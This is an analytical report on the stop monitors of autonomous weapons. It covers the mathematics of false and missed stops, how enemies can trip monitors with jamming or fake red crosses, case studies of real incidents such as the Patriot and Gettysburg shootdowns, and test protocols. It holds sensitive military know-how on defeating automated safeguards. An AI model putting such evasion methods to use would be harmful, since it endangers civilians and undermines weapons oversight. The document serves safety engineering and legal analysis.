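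Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, derived the general form of this limit. He calls a fault that affects every shot at a target a common-mode failure, for example when the defence mistakes a warhead for a decoy. A false stop that cancels every shot has the same effect. If s is its probability, k the effectiveness of one interceptor and n the number of interceptors, then

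P(target destroyed) = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ).

Adding interceptors brings the second factor closer to 1 but leaves the first unchanged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) makes a similar point about the American system against long-range missiles. It describes the assumption that failures are uncorrelated as not completely realistic, because an interceptor's chance of success also depends on the conditions of the shot.

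The 80 per cent figure is optimistic. Wilkening writes that designers of ballistic missile defences expected 80 to 85 per cent, but that Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War apparently achieved between 9 and 25 per cent, and possibly less. At 25 per cent, the expected number of leakers would be 4.5 without false stops and about 4.7 with stops that cancel both shots, so false stops matter most when the defence otherwise works well.

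The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case can be, and a large ship that may survive one hit is unlikely to survive eight. If one false stop shut down the defence against all eight missiles, the expected number of leakers would still be 0.70, but the chance of all eight getting through would be at least 5 per cent, compared with about one in 280 million if each missile's stop were independent of the others.

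Designers can reduce the correlation by basing the second decision on fresh data or a different sensor. Firing the interceptors one after the other also helps, because the monitor can run its check again before the second shot. If designers must keep a stop that cancels both shots, its false-stop rate must fall to about 1.8 per cent to do no more harm than independent stops at 5 per cent.

Independent stops are riskier when the target really is a passenger aircraft, because both interceptors have to stop. If a shared monitor misses 5 per cent of necessary stops, the aircraft faces at least one interceptor in 5 per cent of cases. With two independent monitors that each miss 5 per cent, the figure rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. A sensible compromise is to let strong evidence about the target, such as a verified airliner signal, cancel every shot, while a fault in one interceptor's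 own sensor cancels only that interceptor.

Even a low rate of false stops could let many more drones through in a long campaign. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces were shooting down at least 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). In September they had intercepted about 55 per cent of 2,730. If the same number came in another month, 546 would get through at the reported 80 per cent rate. If false stops cancelled a hypothetical 5 per cent of the successful interceptions, another 109 would get through. F-16s account for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down, so human pilots still make many of the interceptions.

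### The advantage of an enemy without stops

A side whose weapons stop automatically may lose engagements to a side whose weapons do not. Officials usually make this argument about human control rather than monitors. Al Carns, as Britain's armed forces minister, said in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that it must be possible to remove that human when required, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that he considered this consistent with existing British policy.

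Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) argues for more safeguards on military AI but concedes that these safeguards may put a military at a disadvantage against an enemy without them. Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?* quotes Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge, who expects the first state that normalises fully autonomous lethal strikes to "reset expectations for everyone else".

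Carns's argument supports removing the operator from some engagements, but not removing the monitor. A monitor works at machine speed and needs no radio link, so it avoids the two main military objections to human approval.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how electronic warfare impairs weapons that depend on outside signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose anti-jamming device became obsolete within three months. The team then developed optical navigation, which lets a drone continue its mission after jamming cuts all its radio and satellite links.

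*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on dozens of interviews, found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. One or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. People still made the decisions to engage at the time of the study, in March 2025, so these figures are for self-navigating drones, not autonomous weapons.

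These figures still indicate how many more launches an attacker might need if its drones had monitors. A drone with a 75 per cent success rate needs an average of 1.3 launches for each hit (1/0.75). A monitor that wrongly stopped 5 per cent of attacks would raise that to 1.4. Even a poor monitor that wrongly stopped 30 per cent would raise it only to 1.9, compared with 6.7 for a manually controlled drone with a 15 per cent success rate, so a force with monitors would keep most of the advantage of autonomy.

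That conclusion changes if jamming trips the monitor. If jamming caused a stop in 80 per cent of attacks, the success rate would fall from 75 to 15 per cent and the advantage would disappear. The competitive argument is therefore weak when applied to ordinary false stops in attack, but much stronger when applied to false stops in missile defence and to stops that the enemy can cause.

### What missed stops cost

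An enemy whose weapons have no automatic stops also suffers harm when they continue attacks that should have been stopped. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, lists friendly fire, civilian deaths and unintended escalation as possible results when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. He is most concerned about faults that many weapons share. Without anyone to intervene, a faulty weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and others with the same software could fail in the same way. He calls the worst outcome mass fratricide, in which many of a force's weapons attack their own side.

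Munitions' errors can be correlated, as in missile defence. Suppose 100 munitions each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking friendly vehicles in a battle. If the errors are independent, about one munition does so. If they all share a software fault that appears in 1 per cent of battles, the average is still one per battle, but all 100 attack their own side when the fault appears. A monitor helps against such a fault only if it doesn't share the faulty software.

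Killing civilians does not necessarily bring any military gain. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia never reached its intended target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If a monitor had detected that the drone could not get round the building and had disarmed the drone, it would not have prevented a successful Russian attack.

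Escalation is harder to quantify, but an incident in Latvia, a NATO member, illustrates the risk. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility there. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil site and had locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If that theory is right, a simple check that the target was inside Russia might have prevented the strike, provided the drones could still determine their location.

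Governments may also restrict a weapon after a serious mistake. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 engagements a year, and its monitor wrongly stops 49 of them. If a mistaken strike on a bus led ministers to suspend the munition for a month, the force would lose about 83 engagements. A monitor that prevented one such suspension a year would be worth having even if it had no other benefit, because it would save more engagements than it wrongly stopped.

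Some limits on autonomous weapons already have political support. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, has joined the consensus on preparing an instrument on these weapons, though not necessarily a binding one. In the parliamentary answer that set out this position, Britain's defence industry minister also said that such weapons can reduce the risks to personnel and operate where access is contested. A government that wants those benefits has a reason to avoid incidents that would strengthen the case for a ban.

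These costs do not decide the question for every weapon. A state that cares little about civilian deaths and faces no political pressure at home will give weight to few of them, although friendly fire will still hurt it. If a ship faces eight missiles, the 0.38 extra leakers may outweigh everything else.

### Jamming that creates a sanctuary

By tripping the monitor on purpose, a jammer beside the radar can create a sanctuary, an area in which the munition will not attack.

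Removing the monitor would not remove this vulnerability, because jamming would still degrade the evidence. As Oktenli argued for the Modern War Institute, a weapon that keeps full permission in those conditions attacks on worse information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that enemies will exploit autonomous weapons through jamming, misleading inputs and corrupted training data, whether or not the weapons have stops. The radar survives if a monitor stops the attack, but without a monitor the munition may hit the radar, an empty field or a village, and the enemy may be able to influence which.

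Jamming also gives only limited protection against drones. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force. Russian units appeared far better at drowning out signals with noise than at systematically faking them. Noise is easier for a monitor to handle, because the loss of a signal is obvious, whereas a convincing false position can pass a check. Schwennesen identifies video transmission as an acute weakness because nearly all piloted drones need it, but a munition that analyses its own images does not have to transmit them.

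### False signs of protection

The enemy can also deceive the munition's sensors instead of disabling them. A red cross painted on the radar vehicle would trip the emblem condition, and raised hands would trip the surrender condition.

The law treats such tricks differently depending on the sign used and the result. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust. It permits ordinary ruses such as camouflage and decoys.

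| What the enemy does to protect the radar | Legal position under the Protocol |
|---|---|
| Hides it under netting or sets up a decoy | Lawful ruse |
| Paints a red cross on it | Unlawful under Article 38, even if nobody is harmed |
| Has the crew feign surrender, then kill the soldiers who come to capture them | Perfidy under Article 37 |
| Parks a bus full of civilians beside it | Unlawful use of human shields under Article 51(7) |

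Price (2020) points out that the Protocol outlaws perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture someone. Article 37 therefore probably does not apply if a false red cross merely makes a munition turn away. Article 38 does cover this case, because it bans improper use of the emblem whatever the result. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) concludes from this that it makes no legal difference whether the emblem deceives a person or a machine. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes perfidious use of the emblem as a war crime.

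Article 37 is less clear about machines, because it refers to an enemy's "confidence" and to leading him to "believe" something, and on a narrow reading only a person can be deceived in this way. The legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei reject that reading in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes, passes an automated defence and then releases munitions that kill people. In their view, the defence relied on the signal in the sense that matters, because the signal made it hold fire.

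They warn of a "compliance paradox". The more reliably a weapon respects protected signs, the more an enemy gains by faking them. If the law did not forbid this, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the signs, and real medics would lose their protection. Their reading fits the purpose of the rule better than the narrow one, but it covers only deliberate deception that leads to harm. They do not settle where electronic warfare ends and perfidy begins.

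A legal ban's usefulness also depends on enforcement. Chatham House notes that consultations for an ICRC study found no examples of the responsible authorities stepping in to end misuse of the emblem at civilian facilities. Encrypted and authenticated emblems, such as those that Hinck and colleagues propose, would make forgery harder, but they could not stop an army from fixing its own medical service's transmitter to a radar, because the signal would be genuine.

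Some misuse of protective signs does not justify ignoring them. If a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a false one, the munition should turn away from a red cross as long as more than about one in 51 of the vehicles that display the cross and resemble a radar are genuinely medical. An enemy who cheated on that scale could save up to 50 radars for every ambulance spared, which is a heavy military loss. A commander who has evidence that a particular cross is fake can send a weapon with an operator instead.

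The same applies to the bus. Under Article 51(8), the enemy's use of human shields does not release the attacker from the duty to take precautions. A monitor that turns the munition away is then working as designed, even though the enemy benefits from breaking the law.

### Losing only some permissions

Oktenli responds to the jamming problem by proposing that a weapon lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. If it loses its radio link, it can no longer take actions that need an operator's approval, but it may still attack within the commander's limits if its other conditions hold. If it loses satellite navigation, it can keep its permission to attack as long as optical navigation gives a good enough position.

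The reply works best when the stop conditions measure danger directly. If a rule requires a position error below 15 metres, it stops every attack once jamming raises the error to 100 metres. But if the radar is two kilometres inside the marked area, an error of 100 metres cannot put the strike outside it. A rule based on the distance to the boundary would let this attack continue but stop one on a vehicle 50 metres from the edge. The munition would also need a similar margin from any hospital on its list and a separate check for false signals.

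This approach helps less with a small munition that has a single camera, because blinding the camera removes the grounds for every attack. More sensors would add weight and expense, and would help only if the same interference did not disable them all.

Partial permission, which lets a ship under attack keep tracking a missile but not fire at it, is also of little use. If interference removes the evidence needed to fire, the ship needs a second source of evidence or an operator with the authority to fire based on the evidence that remains.

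The reply also fails when a sign is false, but for a different reason. If the munition's camera correctly detects a red cross on a radar vehicle, there is no degraded evidence to set aside. Showing that the cross is fake requires outside information, such as earlier surveillance that showed the vehicle guiding missiles. A munition without a communications link cannot receive that information after launch, so it has to turn away.

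## Stops and missed stops in fielded systems, and how to test a protocol

No government appears to have published an investigation of a false stop by an autonomous weapon. Official inquiries into weapons mostly concern missed stops, in which air defences fired at friendly aircraft. Rockets, aircraft and cars provide better evidence on false and late stops, because their makers and accident investigators often publish what the monitor detected and when it acted.

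### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence missile system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

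Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The radar display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

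The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and its crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery could check encrypted replies but had not loaded the codes for a simpler type of reply that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

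The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. Patriot crews learned to engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on identifying false alarms. If the missile had been real, waiting would have used up part of the battery's minute to respond, but the crew could have spent some of that time collecting better evidence.

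*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. So an automatic monitor that checked the same rules would have let the engagement continue.

After this incident, Hawley writes, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 at the missile's expected position, and the pilot, Lieutenant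 Nathan White, died.

Central Command found instead that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators had confused a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley does explain the error, but in a personal account published 14 years later.

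Each version describes a failed safeguard. In Central Command's version, the batteries and the centre confirmed one another's mistake instead of checking it independently. In Hawley's version, a single setting controlled both preparing to fire and firing, so restoring permission for one restored it for the other. Designers could prevent that by giving the two actions separate permissions.

After the two missed stops, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. It did no damage because no more ballistic missiles came, but it was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

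The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that two of eleven Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft. Those two engagements amount to about one per 20,000 coalition sorties. Both rates are correct, so a manufacturer could report whichever one supported its case.

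The board blamed weak links between air-defence systems, a largely automatic operating protocol designed for heavy missile attacks, and poor IFF performance, which exercises had already revealed. It recommended more operator control. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, cites the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in acquiring and developing software contribute to such accidents. The Army changed its training so that crews practise similar incidents and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

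### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea shows how slowly a human abort can work, although people made the decision to fire. Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew mistook two returning Super Hornet jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the fleet. The ship fired a missile at each jet within about a minute. The two people in one jet ejected before it was hit, and the missile aimed at the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

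*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The radar munition, by comparison, reaches its point of no return 27 seconds after it selects a target. The Gettysburg had working radios and a room full of trained people, so a link to an operator does not ensure that an abort will come in time.

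An automatic monitor would have acted faster, but it might have lacked the evidence to stop. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and that the sailors on watch were unaware it was down. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A monitor that regularly queried an aircraft known to be friendly might have detected the IFF fault earlier, though intermittent faults are easy to miss.

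Air Force Times and TWZ report that the pilot in the near miss accelerated away and the missile's motor burned out. Neither mentions a command to the missile, so the incident does not show that the ship could abort a missile in flight.

The Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' automated combat system. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the faulty equipment, which matters more to monitor designers because one software fault could disable the same stop condition on many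 ships.

### Two cases from 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles.

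On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) adds that the full investigation was still under way and that the Pentagon would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" from then on.

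The published accounts do not establish what the attackers' sensors detected, how long anyone had to stop the attack or whether automation played a part. They show that misidentification remains a problem, but provide no data on stop mechanisms. The Pentagon's new term covers only attacks on American or allied forces, so records kept under that term would leave out a mistaken strike on a bus.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

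A flight termination system shuts down a rocket's engines or blows the rocket up if it may endanger people below. In some rockets, a safety officer sends the command, while in others an onboard computer decides. Like the monitor in a munition, the system has to act before the rocket gets somewhere it could do harm, and a false stop usually destroys the rocket.

Rocket Lab lost its first Electron to a false stop on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after launch from New Zealand, the rocket was on course at an altitude of 224 kilometres. Safety officials then lost reliable data on its position and ended the flight, as their procedures required. The company's investigation found that a contractor had not switched on error correction in its ground equipment, so the position data arrived corrupted. Rocket Lab's own equipment had received good data throughout. The company corrected the setting, and its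 next Electron reached orbit in January 2018.

This case is relevant to any weapon that stops when it loses data. A second, independent receiver already had the information that would have prevented the false stop, but the officials' procedure did not use it. The comparison is weaker on consequences, because Rocket Lab lost a test vehicle over an empty ocean, while a ship that stops defending itself because of one bad data feed may lose its crew.

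An automatic false stop destroyed the Japanese company Space One's first Kairos rocket on 13 March 2024. The rocket blew itself up about five seconds after lift-off because its speed had fallen below the permitted range. The company found that the rocket was working normally. Its solid-fuel motor had produced slightly less thrust than engineers had predicted, and they had based the limits on that prediction. On the second flight, in December 2024, the system ended a flight that had gone off course.

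The Kairos failure is relevant to weapons because the sensors and software worked and the mistake was in the stop condition. If designers set a munition's limits from a calculated normal speed or turning rate, a cold day or an ageing motor could trigger a similar false stop. Designers can find such errors by comparing the limits with recorded flights, but Space One had none because Kairos had not flown before. A munition's maker can fly hundreds of cheap test vehicles with dummy warheads before relying on the limits.

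SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, and its onboard system correctly commanded its destruction. The explosive charges fired, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight, that November.

Forty seconds is twice the length of the radar munition's dive, though the same delay would not apply to a munition, which does not have to destroy a rocket's huge tanks. A test that ended when the monitor sent its command would have recorded the Starship stop as a success, so weapon testers need to keep measuring until the warhead is safe or the munition has turned clear.

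### Ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's ground-collision system, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, shows how to keep false stops rare. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and takes control only when hardly any time remains to avoid a crash. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

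That order makes sense because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In flight tests, engineers found that pilots rarely objected to an activation if less than about a second and a half remained to avoid the ground. The system has been in service since 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The munition can also wait until shortly before the last moment, as long as better evidence is likely to arrive. This works less well when the hazard can move. Unlike a hill, a bus can appear from behind a barn after the munition has used up its spare time. The designers' ranking carries over even less well, because a pilot both puts up with the nuisance and benefits from the rescue, whereas civilians suffer the harm if a munition's designers put uninterrupted attacks ahead of safety. The ranking is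 easier to defend for a ship's gun, because the ship's own crew depends on continued fire.

### The delay in the Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

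At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car could respond, because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to verify the danger and the safety driver time to take over. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The driver had been looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

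A rough calculation shows how much that second mattered. If the car was 22 metres away at 19 metres per second and braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or about 16 miles an hour. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the real speed would have been somewhat higher, but Herzberg would have had a much better chance of surviving.

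Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and kept the manufacturer's emergency brake active. Uber said the revised software would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

Uber's delay resembles the persistence filter in a weapon's monitor. Both prevent false stops by using up time that a real emergency may require. Uber's delay was the same length however much time was left. A munition could instead require several detections in a row while it is still circling and only one near the point of no return. This would increase false stops late in the dive, but a filter at that stage might delay a necessary stop until it was too late to work.

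Engineers can also match the response to the evidence, so that a car brakes lightly when the evidence is weak and hard when it is strong. A munition cannot partly strike a radar, but in the first ten seconds it can return to its circle and look again, and it loses little by doing so.

### Three thousand trials without a miss

Testing a weapon's stop protocol means testing the stop conditions, the threshold, the stopping action and the recovery rule together. Suppose a government wants to show that the missed-stop rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a monitor with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

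0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If the monitor misses a stop, the testers need more trials to support the same claim. They should decide before the test how many misses they will allow.

| Missed-stop rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

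Each of these trials has to contain a reason to stop. If only 20 in 1,000 ordinary engagements contain one, testers would have to run about 150,000 engagements to get 2,995 such trials by chance. In practice, they have to stage the hazards with remote-controlled buses, dummies and marked boundaries.

A good monitor may still fail the test. One that misses 1 stop in 3,000, a third of the misses the requirement allows, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance, it must miss only about 1 in 28,000. Manufacturers will therefore be tempted to repeat a failed test. A monitor that misses exactly 1 stop in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one in ten. A test report should include every attempt, and trials of earlier software should not count towards the total unless engineers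 can show that the changes made since then do not affect the stop.

The trials must also differ from one another. Suppose testers use 30 scenes and fly each one 100 times with small variations. If results within a scene have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction for clustering divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3,000 flights then provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, which would rule out a rate of about 1.1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Adding new scenes would improve the test far more than repeating existing ones.

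Testers need a separate set of lawful engagements to measure false stops. If the monitor breaks off 50 of 1,000, its false-stop rate is 5 per cent, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Testers must use the same threshold for this set as for the one that measures missed stops. Otherwise, a manufacturer could measure missed stops with a cautious setting and false stops with a permissive one, and report two good figures that the weapon does not achieve at any single setting.

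### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation makes timing tests practical. Testers can have a bus appear at second 12, then at 12.1, and so on until the munition no longer turns away in time. They can repeat the same dive with a different camera or threshold. They can also include surrendering crews and failed sensors without endangering anyone. Even a crude simulator can reveal errors in the software's logic, such as a permission that returns when it should not.

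Simulation cannot establish how often a monitor fails in conditions that the simulator does not reproduce. If a monitor completes 100,000 simulated trials without a miss, testers can claim a missed-stop rate below about 1 in 33,000 for the simulated world. Suppose 1 in 200 real hazards involves something the simulator leaves out, such as dust on the lens, and the monitor misses half of these. Its real missed-stop rate is then at least 1 in 400, and another million simulated trials would not reveal the problem.

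Testers therefore need real flights to check both the simulator and the monitor. They can reproduce a sample of the flights in simulation and compare when the monitor tripped in the real and simulated versions. Close agreement supports using the simulator for similar conditions, but not for a new climate or camera. Chenni and colleagues' spacecraft experiment shows how large the gap between synthetic and real images can be.

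### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works in realistic use, while live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As issued, it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI.

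One of its strictest rules requires testers to keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training, validation or ordinary test data, and not to show it to the developers. The dataset must represent realistic operations and include examples unlike those used in training. These requirements make it harder for developers to tune a monitor to the test, but testers cannot use a dataset of images to establish whether a munition can turn in time.

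The manual also requires testers to evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system, including its operators, and to examine whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Live-fire testing must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. Simulation can complement live data if checks show that it represents the system and its surroundings accurately enough.

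Under the manual, test organisations must, among other things, support the monitoring of systems in service, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and the ability to return to earlier versions or safer modes when performance becomes problematic. The manual does not set a missed-stop rate, a number of trials or a maximum delay.

It does require test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall. In the earlier example of 1,000 engagements, the monitor made 95 per cent of the necessary stops (its recall), but only 28 per cent of the stops it made were correct (its precision). Of all its decisions, 95 per cent were correct (its accuracy). Judged on accuracy alone, a monitor that never tripped would do better, at 98 per cent, because 980 of the engagements ought to continue.

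The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and recommends revising the measures as testing proceeds. This is a sensible way to find better measures, but testers should fix the pass mark before the final trials. Otherwise they could choose a measure on which the weapon happens to do well.

### Recording the permission state

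A test that records only hits and misses can overlook dangerous moments that happen to end well. To catch these moments, Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute would have testers record which permissions a weapon holds throughout simulated interference.

Suppose testers jam the radar munition's navigation for one second in every ten during a one-minute flight, starting at second 5. The monitor takes 0.4 seconds to detect each pulse. With the simple recovery rule from the earlier example, and with a deliberate rule that waits for ten clean seconds, the log of this invented test would show:

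| | Simple rule | Deliberate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time with permission to attack on bad evidence | 2.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Time without permission despite good evidence | None | 49 seconds |
| Changes of permission | 12 | 1 |

If no target appeared during that minute, neither version would attack, and a test that recorded only strikes would give both the same result. The log shows that one version could have attacked on bad evidence six times, while the jammer kept the other from attacking for nearly the whole flight. Commanders and lawyers could then decide which problem matters more for the mission.

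The log needs an independent measurement, such as the munition's position from ground-based tracking. If testers relied on the munition's own estimates, a convincing false satellite signal would look like good evidence. They should also keep separate records of permission to track, to prepare and to fire. On Hawley's account, such a log could have shown before the war that returning a Patriot launcher to ready in automatic mode also restored permission to fire.

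The ten records logged each second of a flight are not independent, so testers cannot count a one-minute log as 600 of the 2,995 trials they need. They should also vary the timing of the jamming, because developers who know the pattern can choose a recovery rule that defeats it. Some tests should be unscripted, given the errors that Hawley reports from the Patriot's operational tests.

### Figures a test report should give

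A test report should give the following figures for one fixed version of the software and one set of thresholds:

- The number of trials that contained a reason to stop, the number of missed stops, and the highest missed-stop rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence. The report should separate buses, people on foot, emblems, surrender and boundaries, because 2,900 easy boundary checks can hide a failure to recognise surrender.
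- The number of lawful engagements and false stops, with the time of each false stop and whether the munition survived and could attack again.
- The expected share of stops that are correct, for several base rates.
- The delay from the appearance of a hazard to the moment when the munition has turned clear or disarmed. An average is not enough, since a munition that usually needs one second may sometimes need four. The report should include the slowest 1 per cent of cases and the time left before the point of no return.
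- How often the stopping action failed after the monitor had tripped.
- How long the weapon held permission to attack on bad evidence during interference, how long it lacked permission despite good evidence, and how often its permission changed.
- For supervised weapons, how often operators overrode correct stops and how often they upheld false ones.
- The number of real flights, simulated flights and distinct scenes, and how often simulation and reality disagreed.
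- The weather, terrain, targets and types of interference in the trials, and every failed or abandoned attempt.

Militaries have a reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knows about a ten-second recovery rule can time a jammer to exploit it. They could share exact thresholds and jamming patterns only with the officials who approve the weapon and the lawyers who review it. Publishing overall error rates and the number of trials would help an enemy much less, and would let other governments judge whether a claimed missed-stop rate rests on 3,000 trials or 30.
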